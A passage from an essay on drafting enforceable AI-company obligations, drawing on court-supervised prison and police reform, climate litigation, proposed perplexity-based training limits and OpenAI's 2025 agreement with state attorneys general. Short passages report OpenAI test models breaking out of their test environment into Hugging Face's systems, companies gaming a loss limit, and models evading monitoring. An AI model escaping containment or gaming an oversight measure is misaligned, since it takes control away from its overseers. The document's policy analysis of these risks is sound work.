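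Lon Fuller had already made the best-known argument on the other side in "The Forms and Limits of Adjudication", which he circulated in the 1950s and which was published in 1978, after his death. He called problems "polycentric" when their parts all affect each other, and compared them to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. Whether a museum should get one painting depends on which others it gets.

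Fuller thought courts work by letting each side present evidence and arguments on a defined question. In a polycentric problem, the question keeps changing because each possible answer affects different people in different ways, and many of them are not in court. When a judge orders a prison to put more guards in one wing, the prison takes them from another. A judge who ordered an AI company to double its testing of one model might delay its security work on another, and might not hear about the delay until later.

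The monitor and Judge Swain have described the problems at Rikers as "polycentric". Fuller would have seen that as a reason for a court to stay out, but Swain treated it as a reason to appoint a full-time manager who could handle all the parts together. Her solution partly supports Fuller's point, since the manager will make most of the decisions without hearing arguments in court. Fuller's objection is much weaker against a minimum requirement. For example, the Arkansas judge could limit isolation to 30 days without working out the best way to run a prison.

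Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod had both brought such cases as environmental lawyers, but attacked them in *Democracy by Decree* (2003). They argued that a small group of lawyers, experts and officials makes the real decisions in private negotiations. Officials may be happy to lose, because a decree protects their budget and lets them blame the judge. The next mayor inherits promises that voters cannot change. Sandler and Schoenbrod wanted judges to enforce rights but leave policy to elected officials, and to issue shorter orders that are easier to end.

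Some of this applies to companies. A chief executive might agree to a vague decree that burdens a successor, and a regulator might accept it to get a good headline. But nobody elected OpenAI's board, so the democratic objection is much weaker.

Charles Sabel and William Simon, in "Destabilization Rights" (2004), thought both sides were arguing about an outdated kind of court order. Judges had once tried to dictate every detail, but they found that newer decrees increasingly set goals and ways of measuring them. The institution chose its own methods, published its results and revised its plan as it learned. The court's main contribution was to make the old arrangement impossible to continue, so everyone had to negotiate a new one.

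Their approach suits AI, where fixed safety measures soon go out of date. Deml's yearly plans are a version of it. But it depends on the institution being able to learn, and Rikers had years of measurement and revised plans before Deml arrived. It also needs someone outside the institution to judge whether a revision improves the plan or weakens it.

### The retreat

From the 1990s the Supreme Court and Congress made structural injunctions harder to get and easier to end, partly because of a case about schools in Kansas City. A judge there had ordered improvements costing more than a billion dollars, including a planetarium and a 25-acre farm, in the hope that excellent schools would attract white pupils from the suburbs. In *Missouri v. Jenkins* (1995), the Supreme Court held that he could not pursue a goal that reached beyond the city's school district, because the violation he had found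 was inside it. He also could not keep the order in force merely because pupils scored below national norms, since many things besides past segregation affect test scores.

In *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), the Supreme Court threw out a highly detailed order about Arizona's prison law libraries. An Arizona judge had set the libraries' opening hours, the qualifications of librarians and the content of a video course in legal research. The judge had found only two prisoners who lost the chance to pursue a legal claim, both of whom had trouble reading, and this could not justify rules for every prison library in the state. An order that goes further than the proven violation can therefore be overturned even if its terms are exact. If an AI company broke its duty by withholding a test report, a court could make it hand over the report, but probably could not redesign its safety department.

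The same year, Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which requires orders about prison conditions to be "narrowly drawn", go no further than necessary to correct the violation, and use the least intrusive means. Only a panel of three judges can order a reduction in prisoner numbers, and only after milder orders have failed. Two years after a judge grants an order, the prison can ask to end it, and the judge must agree unless the order is still needed to correct a current and ongoing violation. The Act does not apply to companies, but its two-year rule is useful to drafters because it makes whoever wants to keep a duty show regularly that it is still needed.

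In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court had already made consent decrees easier to change. Boston's sheriff had agreed in 1979 to build a jail with a single cell for each prisoner. When the number of prisoners grew, he wanted to put two in some cells. The Court said that a party who wants to change a decree must show a significant change in the facts or the law and propose a revision that fits that change. A party cannot normally rely on a change that it expected when it signed. An AI company that agreed to a decree today would struggle to argue later that it had not expected models to become more capable.

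*Horne v. Flores* (2009) arose after a judge ruled in 2000 that Arizona was not properly funding English teaching in the border town of Nogales, and later imposed fines that started at $500,000 a day. Arizona said that Nogales had since improved its teaching and management. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether Nogales now complied with the law by any means, even if the state had not provided the money. The Court worried that old decrees would bind new officials after the original violation had ended. The decision shows why drafters should specify whether a duty ends when the company has taken the listed steps or when it has achieved their purpose. Otherwise, a company that failed to take the steps could claim that it had achieved the purpose anyway.

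### What the orders achieved

The effects of court supervision are difficult to measure because judges intervene in the worst institutions. These institutions may improve after a scandal even without a court order, or stay worse than others even if an order helped. The better studies compare changes over time in places with and without court intervention.

*Intended and Unintended Consequences of Prison Reform* (2014), by Richard Boylan and Naci Mocan, examined what happened after federal courts condemned crowding in American state prisons. The court orders led states to spend more on each prisoner, reduced prisoner deaths, and lowered the share of the population in prison. But states appear to have paid for part of this by cutting welfare payments, and the people who lost those payments had no lawyer in the prison case. Fuller worried about this kind of effect.

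Steven Levitt (1996) studied twelve states where court cases covered the whole prison system. Before the lawsuits, their prison populations were growing faster than the national average. After the final rulings, growth was roughly five percentage points a year below the average. Levitt estimated that each one-prisoner reduction led to about 15 more crimes a year. That estimate may not hold for every period. When Magnus Lofstrom and Steven Raphael studied California after the *Plata* decision, they found no clear increase in violent crime, though car thefts rose.

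The evidence on police consent decrees is also fairly encouraging. Zachary Powell and colleagues (2017) studied 23 police departments and found that civil rights lawsuits fell by between 23 and 36 percent under a decree. Li Sian Goh (2020) compared police departments under federal intervention with others and estimated that decrees with a court-appointed monitor reduced killings by police by about 29 percent. These findings need serious qualification, because departments with decrees differ from the others in ways that no study can fully adjust for, and lawsuits are an imperfect measure of misconduct.

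Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer (2020) studied the federal investigations that usually come before a decree. Crime fell slightly after most of them, but it rose sharply after five that followed police killings that had caused national outrage. Devi and Fryer estimated almost 900 additional homicides in those cities over two years, and thought the most likely cause was that officers had abruptly cut back on policing. People who fear punishment for a bad decision may make fewer decisions, which is close to what Hoffmann predicted for shop managers under threat of contempt.

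Another drawback is how long these cases take. Schlanger's *Civil Rights Injunctions over Time* (2006) found that jail and prison orders remained common well into the 1990s, after many scholars thought judges had given up on them. Orders became rarer after the 1996 Act, and new ones tended to be narrower and to need more evidence. The table shows how some of the main cases went.

| Institution | Main requirement | Result |
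|---|---|---|
| Alabama mental hospitals | Detailed standards for staff, space and treatment | Ended in 2003, after 33 years |
| Arkansas prisons | Limits on isolation, food and crowding, after looser orders failed | Ended in 1982, after 13 years |
| California prisons | No more than 137.5 percent of design capacity | Target reached about five and a half years after the 2009 order; health care cases continue |
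| Oakland police | About 50 reform tasks, originally meant to take five years | Ended in September 2026, after 23 years |
| New York City jails | Hundreds of provisions | More violence after nine years; outside manager since 2026 |

*Judge ends federal oversight over Oakland PD after 23 years* (Fernandez, 2026) describes the court oversight of Oakland's police as the longest of any police department in American history. *Chicago PD reaches preliminary compliance milestone with consent decree* (Police1, 2026) reports that Chicago's police have reached preliminary compliance with 99 percent of the duties that their monitors can check. Preliminary compliance mainly requires a department to have written the right policies. The department must still train its officers and show that they follow the policies on the street.

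New York's police show how large that gap can be. A monitor has overseen their stop-and-frisk practices for more than a decade. For 2025 she examined a sample of 603 stops and found that the specialised units missed nearly every benchmark she had set (Lane 2026, *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds*). An AI company could likewise publish an excellent safety policy that its engineers ignore when a release is late. A monitor would have to sample actual releases to detect this.

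### What went with compliance

These cases are too few and too different to prove what makes an order work. Still, the clearest successes involved things officials could count and had the power to change. Arkansas could let a man out of isolation on the thirtieth day, and California could change who went to prison. At Rikers, the department had to change what thousands of guards did on every shift, and it did not know where they all were. Before imposing an obligation on a company, a judge or drafter should therefore check whether its managers are able to carry it out.

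A short list of priorities also seems better than hundreds of equal duties, because a long list can make each item harder to enforce. When a New York prisoners' group asked for a contempt ruling in 2022 over a single clause on tracking new arrivals, Swain refused. The department had taken substantial steps to comply, and she added that a ruling on one provision among hundreds would distract it from more basic work.

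Monitors helped most when they could see conditions for themselves and talk to staff in private. Goh's results also suggest that monitors help, since the reduction in killings was associated with decrees that had a monitor. But a monitor can only report, and the New York monitor's first 50 reports did not make the jails safer because for years the city faced no serious consequence for ignoring them. Alabama's officials knew from the start what would happen if they failed, but they also acted slowly.

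Outside support probably mattered as much as the wording, and court supervision seems to work best when somebody else with power wants the same result. Southern schools desegregated once Congress put their funding at risk, and California's voters helped the state meet its prison population cap.

### How an AI company differs

A judge can intervene in a prison on such a scale because the prison has violated a constitutional right. An AI company's mission creates no such right. A court would have to find a breach of charity law, corporate law, a statute or a contract. Under the reasoning in *Jenkins* and *Lewis*, the remedy could go no further than that breach, so a single broken promise would rarely justify reorganising the company.

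A company also lacks some of the protections that public bodies have. Judges hesitate to overrule elected officials or spend taxpayers' money, and neither concern applies to OpenAI Group or Anthropic. Fines should also work better against a company, because they come out of its profits and give its shareholders a reason to complain. When New York City paid $37.2 million in the 2022 financial year to settle claims against its correction department, the money came from taxpayers rather than from the people running the jails. A company's chief executive can also usually change staff and budgets faster than a jail commissioner can, without needing a judge to override a law.

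A court could also forbid an AI company from releasing a product until it has completed a specified test, and let the company decide how quickly to do it. Judges hardly have this option with jails, because New York cannot stop holding people who are awaiting trial. But unlike a prison system, a company can move its research to another country, sell the relevant business or dissolve.

The harder difference is that a monitor would see less at an AI company than in a jail or hospital. Fires, fights and deaths in a jail are easy to count, and the prisoners have lawyers who will complain about them. Johnson could also rely on psychiatrists who largely agreed on what a decent hospital needed. Most people whom an unsafe AI model might harm would know nothing about it beforehand, and experts still disagree about which tests are enough. A monitor would depend heavily on the company's records and on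 employees willing to talk, so the right to interview employees in private may matter even more than it did at Rikers.

Court supervision is also slow. OpenAI is about eleven years old, and the Oakland police spent more than twice that long under court oversight. Even the California prison cap, a single number checked against a weekly count, took more than five years to meet. An AI company may release several generations of models in that time, so a duty that matters for the next release needs a deadline before that release and a consequence that does not require new hearings.

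## How to turn a purpose into obligations

To make "benefits all of humanity" enforceable, a drafter has to work out what the company would do differently if it took the purpose seriously and write those acts down as separate duties, rather than just define the words.

### The drafting procedure

1. Split the purpose into parts and list the ways the company could fail at each. People who can't agree on what safe development means will often agree that a particular event was a failure.
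2. For each failure, find the last decision at which somebody in the company could have prevented it.
3. Attach a duty to that decision. Name who must act, the act, the deadline, the evidence, who decides a dispute and what follows from a breach.
4. Give the draft to a lawyer and ask for the cheapest way to comply. If the failure could still easily happen, rewrite the duty.
5. List the failures that no duty covers, because only the broad purpose will apply to them.

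For example, an AI company can hardly benefit humanity if it loses control of its models, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when models it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The last decision before a failure like that is the decision to start the test, so a drafter could write this duty:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The head of security, on the company's behalf |
| What is the act? | Hire an outside firm to try to break out of the test environment, and close every route it finds |
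| By when? | In the 30 days before the company first runs a new model there |
| What is the evidence? | The firm's signed report and a log of its attempts |
| Who decides a dispute? | A named evaluator, within five working days, before anyone can go to court |
| What follows from a breach? | The company may not run the model there until it has a complete report |

The last answer matters because it takes effect without a hearing. The duty is no guarantee, since a model might find a route the company missed. But an outsider could tell from two documents whether the company had kept its promise.

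### Seven kinds of obligation

Most duties that a drafter might want are of one of these kinds. The figures are only illustrations.

| Kind | Example for an AI company | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Do not use a new model for AI research in the 60 days after training it | The company can do nearly the same thing with a slightly older model |
| Required result | Let no copy of a model leave the company without permission | A careful company can be unlucky, and a careless one lucky |
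| Required procedure | Run a listed set of tests before each release | Staff can run the tests and ignore the results |
| Disclosure | Publish the results within 30 days | Nobody has to act on them |
| Capability trigger | If a model can help novices make a biological weapon, do not release it until its safeguards pass a test | The test may miss the capability |
| Decision right | A safety committee can block any release | The committee may never use its power |
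| Committed resources | Give safety research 10 percent of computing power each quarter | The company can relabel other work as safety research |

The forbidden act is adapted from an idea of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wants AI developers to wait a set number of days before they use their most advanced internal models for AI research, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his principles for AI legislation, which also include risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access. A drafter will usually need a combination like this, because one kind of duty can make up for another's weakness. For example, staff will find it harder to ignore test results if the company must send them to a committee that can block the release.

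A promise of resources needs a schedule. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. But OpenAI had set no yearly amounts, so it could have argued until 2027 that it was not late.

Capability triggers are attractive because they impose no obligations until a model becomes dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes how some developers already name in advance the capabilities that would require safeguards. To test for one of them, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps in making a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much the model improves their success rate. A drafter would have to specify how large an improvement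 counts, because experts would again have to argue in court over what a term like "significant help" means.

The tests may not be good enough. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy warned that commitments of this kind rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to play that role. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes a related problem. Developers justify a release partly by showing that the model's abilities fall below some dangerous level, and they can't show this once models do well on every test they have. The contract should therefore say what happens if a test is inconclusive. The cautious option is to treat the trigger as met unless the company can rule out the capability.

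### Paying for clarity now or later

Louis Kaplow's "Rules Versus Standards" (1992) is the classic economic account of how exact a law should be. The drafter of a rule works out what the law requires before anyone acts, while a standard leaves that to a judge afterwards, so everyone who has to comply must guess what the judge will decide. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to use, and the extra work is worthwhile when the same question comes up often.

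Suppose an attorney general and an AI company are negotiating a five-year duty to test new models. They could write "adequate testing" in an afternoon, or spend months working with experts to agree on a list of tests. The table gives invented costs for each option.

| Cost | "Adequate testing" | List of tests |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Four yearly revisions | None | $1,200,000 |
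| Legal advice on 12 releases | $720,000 | $120,000 |
| Each dispute | $400,000 | $40,000 |

The list costs $480,000 more to draft and saves $360,000 per dispute, so on those figures alone it would be cheaper from the second dispute onwards. But tests for AI models go out of date quickly, and revising the list every year raises the extra cost to $1.68 million, which would take five disputes to recover. The list also makes it much cheaper for the company's lawyers to advise on a release, because they only have to check the list. That saves $600,000, so the two approaches cost the same if there are three disputes in five years.

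This calculation leaves out whether the tests would catch a dangerous model, which could easily matter more than all the legal costs. Kaplow did point out one benefit of rules that bears on safety, which is that people are more likely to comply with a law if it is easy to find out what it requires.

Robert Scott and George Triantis made a similar argument about contracts in "Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design" (2006). Businesses can pay to draft a precise term, or leave it vague and pay for litigation if there is a dispute. Since most contracts never reach court, businesses may sensibly choose the vague term. A judge also knows what happened after the contract was drafted, which the drafter could not. The phrase "commercially reasonable efforts" lets the judge choose the facts that best show whether a party tried.

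That helps explain why mission clauses are vague, but it doesn't justify the vagueness. Scott and Triantis were writing about two businesses that would both bear the costs of a badly designed contract. A company that writes itself a vague mission saves drafting costs and faces little litigation because so few people can sue. The public, which had no part in the drafting, bears most of the loss if nobody enforces the mission.

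### Facts that an outsider can check

Economists distinguish between observable facts, which the people involved know, and verifiable facts, which they can prove to an outsider such as a court. Everyone on a testing team may know that managers rushed the work, but they would struggle to prove it to a judge. They could prove that a ten-day test began on Monday and the company released the model that Wednesday. A drafter can substitute the verifiable fact for the observable one by requiring ten days of testing.

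The substitute is never perfect, because managers could wait ten days and ignore the results. It works best when faking compliance would take nearly as much effort as complying.

Whether a fact is verifiable depends partly on the cost of proving it, which the drafter can reduce. Scott and Triantis noted that parties can also decide in advance who must prove what. A company could agree to log every test and to have a missing entry count as proof that it did not run the test. The company would then have reason to keep complete records. The court in the Ballantine beer case shifted the burden of proof to Falstaff in much the same way.

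### Making the company write its own plan

If the drafter doesn't know which safeguards will work, the company may have to choose them. In "Management-Based Regulation" (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer compared three things a regulator can require: particular equipment or methods, a measured result, or a process in which the firm studies its own risks and writes a plan to control them. Requiring a method makes sense when firms are alike and one method suits them all. The regulator should require a result when firms differ but it can measure the result cheaply. They thought plans were most useful when firms differ and results are hard to measure.

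Their examples included American food-safety rules, which require seafood processors to identify where contamination could occur, set limits for each point and keep records. AI safety looks similar because developers build and use their models differently, and nobody can directly measure how much a company has lowered the chance of a disaster. Several AI companies already publish safety frameworks that are plans of this kind.

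A firm may write a weak plan or fail to carry out a good one. A Massachusetts law made factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not make them carry out the plan. In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear compared factories in states with and without planning laws and found that the laws cut toxic releases by roughly 30 percent, but only for about six years. So planning can change what firms do, but probably not for long on its own. Factories could also save money by using fewer chemicals, whereas safety work often delays an AI company's products.

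A drafter who relies on a plan should therefore specify what it must cover, require the company to follow it, and give an outsider the power to reject it. The company should also have to give notice before it weakens the plan. Otherwise, it could avoid a breach by rewriting the plan just before a release. The FTC's newer data-security orders are a reasonable model because they require both a plan and fixed minimum measures.

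### Where a number comes from

Numbers make duties easy to check, but somebody has to justify them. Two Dutch climate cases show how differently courts can treat a percentage.

The Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group, and about 900 citizens sued the Dutch state. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the state to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019. It found that climate change threatened the rights to life and to private and family life, which the state had to protect under the European Convention on Human Rights.

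The Convention contains no percentage, so the judges had to find one elsewhere. In 2007 the UN's panel of climate scientists had reported that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of limiting warming to two degrees. Governments had repeatedly referred to that range at climate conferences. The Netherlands had aimed for a 30 percent cut until about 2011, and could not give a scientific reason for lowering its target. The courts ordered a cut of 25 percent, the bottom of the range, and let the government decide how to achieve it. The country narrowly met the target, helped by the pandemic and a mild winter.

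The campaign group Milieudefensie brought the case that led to the 2021 order against Shell. The 45 percent cut was measured from 2019 levels and included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuels, which Shell had to make its best efforts to reduce. The figure came from scientific estimates of what the whole world would need to do to keep warming to 1.5 degrees.

The appeal court removed the number in 2024 because a world average did not show how much one company had to cut. If Shell sold gas to a customer that had been burning coal, for instance, Shell's emissions figure would go up even though the world's emissions went down. Estimates for the oil and gas industry also varied too much to yield a single percentage. Shell already had a target to cut emissions from its own operations by 50 percent from 2016 levels, and the court saw no sign that Shell would miss it.

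Milieudefensie appealed again. *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026) reports that Shell was still defending the case before the Dutch Supreme Court in October 2026. The number could therefore still be reinstated.

The main difference is that the 25 percent figure applied to countries like the Netherlands, and the Dutch government had accepted the reasoning behind it, while the 45 percent figure applied to the world as a whole. Someone drafting AI obligations has no equivalent of the UN range, because experts have not agreed on a safe level of capability or risk. The most defensible number will often be one the company has already published or used internally. If there is no such number, the two sides can negotiate one and record their reasons.

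A court can sometimes enforce an obligation that sets no numerical target. In June 2026 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for emissions from customers who burn its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). Campaigners had sued under a French law that makes large companies publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm. A judge can tell that a plan omits a whole category of harm without deciding what the target should be. Similarly, a court could require an AI company's safety plan to cover models it uses only internally.

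### A limit based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki also proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

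A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To score it, researchers take the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. Researchers also call this average the loss, or the pretraining loss when they measure it after a model's initial training on text. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69 and have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who is worried about models reaching a similar score. He expects "further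 transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 and does not know what they will be.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and they argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. OpenAI employees have stressed that this was not a specific proposal, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished contract, but half of the drafter's questions still have no answer. If each company adopted the limit for itself, there might also be nobody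 with the right to enforce it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own scores, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

One problem is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems or behaving well. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of 0.902 to 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI's loss scores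 barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a company could cheat with almost no downside, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Replying to a similar comment on his post, Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately spoiling the score would be trivial, but said most other measures would be even easier to manipulate.

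The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the pause to find better training methods and might then jump well past the limit as soon as it was lifted.

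Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 350 for each. If the first splits the page into 500 tokens and the second into 600, the first scores 0.70 and the second 0.58. A limit of 0.68 would stop only the second model. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would restrict Anthropic first. A drafter could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and having an outside evaluator test every model on the same secret text.

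Pretraining loss, however carefully defined, can't measure what reinforcement learning does to a model afterwards. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures. These measures reflect the danger more directly but are harder to define. For example, it isn't obvious how a court would verify that AI had doubled the speed of AI research.

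Both companies also have a commercial interest in which measure others adopt. A sensible compromise might be a limit that applies once a model crosses any of several thresholds, including one for loss. The limit would still need frequent revision. California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the computing used in training, a measure that once looked easy to regulate. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of its most advanced, with less than that.

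### The case for keeping the broad purpose

A company's best argument against adopting exact duties is that nobody can foresee what AI will do. If OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to open-source everything, and not just "when applicable", the company might now have to release models that could help someone attack a computer network. A broad purpose lets directors change course when an old promise would do harm.

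With exact duties, a company can also see what it can get away with. If it must test for six dangers, it has less reason to look for a seventh. A clever lawyer can find a way around almost any threshold, and staff who spend their time documenting compliance may stop asking whether a model is safe. The monitor at Rikers Island had a similar worry about long lists of duties.

These are good reasons to keep the purpose, but the company can write specific obligations as well. American courts already read unclear contract terms in light of what the parties were trying to achieve, and the Restatement (Second) of Contracts gives great weight to their main purpose if a court can identify it. Suppose a company agreed not to use a model with a log-perplexity below 0.70, then altered the training so that an equally capable model scored 0.71. The company would have complied with the literal terms. If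 the contract also said that the limit was meant to keep models within what people can monitor, an evaluator would have a much stronger argument that the company had breached it.

However, the purpose can only help a judge interpret a duty. It won't create a new one, and a judge is unlikely to use it to override clear words. Where a breach could lead to contempt, the drafter should also expressly forbid the evasion, for example by banning any change to training or measurement meant to worsen the score.

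A separate duty should cover unforeseen dangers. The company could promise that, within ten days of discovering a serious risk its other duties don't cover, it will tell the evaluator in writing what the risk is and what it plans to do about it. A court could check whether the company had sent this notice, even if the plan in it was poor.

Directors should also be able to ask the evaluator to change a duty that has become harmful. They would explain in writing how the new version would serve the purpose at least as well as the old one. The old duty would stay in force until the evaluator agreed, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

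## Judging existing commitments: OpenAI's agreement with two states and Anthropic's trust

In October 2025, OpenAI made the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, promises that are more specific than its mission. In return, they did not oppose its restructuring. Anthropic has no such agreement with a state, but a trust elects most of its directors. To judge either arrangement, one can ask what a court would do if the company broke each term.

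### A contract without penalties

The 2025 memorandum, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta has published in full, is a contract between him and OpenAI's nonprofit. The first 21 of its 28 numbered paragraphs contain OpenAI's commitments, and the rest deal with matters such as disputes and termination. No judge has adopted the memorandum as an order, so breaking it is not contempt. Bonta would have to sue, win an order for specific performance, and go back to court if OpenAI disobeyed that order.

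Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so Bonta would not have to argue about where to sue a Delaware corporation. But the two sides did not choose a governing law, and paragraph 5 defines the directors' duties by Delaware law. A California judge might therefore have to apply Delaware law to the most important part of the case.

The agreement includes no fines, no period for fixing a breach, and no outside monitor. Bonta's biggest threat is in paragraph 22, where his promise not to object depends on OpenAI having told him every material fact. If OpenAI withheld one, he could object, but a judge would be reluctant to undo a restructuring that investors have relied on for a year, and nobody would attempt that over a late report.

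Paragraph 20 requires the nonprofit to pay for experts the attorney general hires, which helps an office that OpenAI can easily outspend. But the nonprofit pays only for reviews of the few transactions that require 21 days' notice. If Bonta wanted an engineer to examine OpenAI's safety testing, California would have to pay. The money also comes from the nonprofit rather than the business it controls.

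Another weakness is that many of the promises concern OpenAI Group, which is not a party to the agreement. The only parties are Bonta and the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group filed its certificate as a public benefit corporation a day later. In paragraph 17, for example, the nonprofit promises that OpenAI Group, its subsidiary, will publish a yearly report. A court could order the nonprofit to use its control over the subsidiary, but if the court ordered OpenAI Group itself to comply, the company could argue that the agreement doesn't bind it.

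OpenAI could also argue that a few of the commitments only describe its plans, though most use "will" or "shall" and look like promises. The commitments appear under the heading "Representations", followed by "It is therefore agreed". A representation is a statement of fact, an agreement is a promise, and the remedies for a false statement differ from those for a broken promise.

### Promises a court could enforce as written

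Eight of the paragraphs are definite enough for a judge to enforce without deciding what benefits humanity. Several mention Class N stock, which gives the nonprofit the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors.

| Paragraph | Promise | What a judge would look at | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | OpenAI Group publishes the OpenAI Charter | Its website | Publishing principles is not the same as following them |
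| 7 | OpenAI Group gets the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of change, including a sale of major assets | Signed approvals | Lasts only while the nonprofit keeps its Class N stock |
| 10 | The safety committee's chair stays off OpenAI Group's board, but attends its meetings and gets its papers | Board lists, minutes and emails | The chair can watch but not vote |
| 14 | Within a year, a second nonprofit director is not on OpenAI Group's board | Board lists | The word "current", discussed below |
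| 17 | OpenAI Group reports publicly on its progress at least once a year | The report | No set contents, measures or first date |
| 18 | Some nonprofit directors are available to meet the attorney general twice a year, and senior executives every quarter | Letters and diaries | They only have to be "available" |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes | The date on the notice | Notice is not a veto |
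| 21 | Directors on both boards have yearly training in their duties | Attendance records | OpenAI Group's own compliance officer helps to give it |

The lawyers drafted the 21-day notice requirement most carefully. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to that company's mission, weaker rights for the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The period does not start until the notice includes all the material facts, and a notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day. A judge could easily stop the nonprofit from signing before the period ends.

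After 21 days, though, the nonprofit may go ahead unless Bonta finds another legal ground to stop it. The paragraph therefore gives him time to prepare a lawsuit but no new legal ground for one. His public description made the deal sound stronger than its terms. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) mentions a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California". Paragraph 1 makes that promise subject to the directors' duties and to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission, and paragraph 19 allows for the possibility that OpenAI might leave.

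Paragraph 17 requires more frequent and more public reports than Delaware's statute does. But the statute makes the board set objectives and standards, while paragraph 17 requires only that the company's reports "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", and a company can nearly always find some progress to describe.

### Powers that somebody has to use

Paragraph 11 confirms that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models". It can do this even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Paragraph 9 also requires the nonprofit and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security.

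If the committee halted a model and OpenAI Group released it anyway, the nonprofit could ask for an injunction. The judge would only have to decide whether the committee had ordered the halt, not whether the model was dangerous. This is the main advantage of giving someone the power to decide instead of imposing a standard.

A court could do much less about a committee that never says no. Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that the attorneys general could step in if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons, because its members owe their duties to the mission. That seems right in principle, but an attorney general would have to prove why several people did nothing. The group therefore wanted the attorneys general to insist on written reasons at the time of each important safety decision, and on full-time staff for the committee, since a few part-time directors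 can't keep track of a company with thousands of employees. The memorandum doesn't require written reasons or full-time staff.

The limits of the committee's power are also hard to find. Paragraph 9 defines them by a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and by "current practice prior to the Recapitalization". Past practice can be a good benchmark if someone has recorded it, but when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment, the resolution was not public, and outsiders could not tell what the committee had been able to approve or block.

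In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped during testing, before any release. The committee oversees "model development" as well as deployment, so it could have demanded a safer test environment beforehand. But the only drastic measure paragraph 11 names is halting a release. A drafter could cover this kind of failure by adding a power to stop training runs and internal tests.

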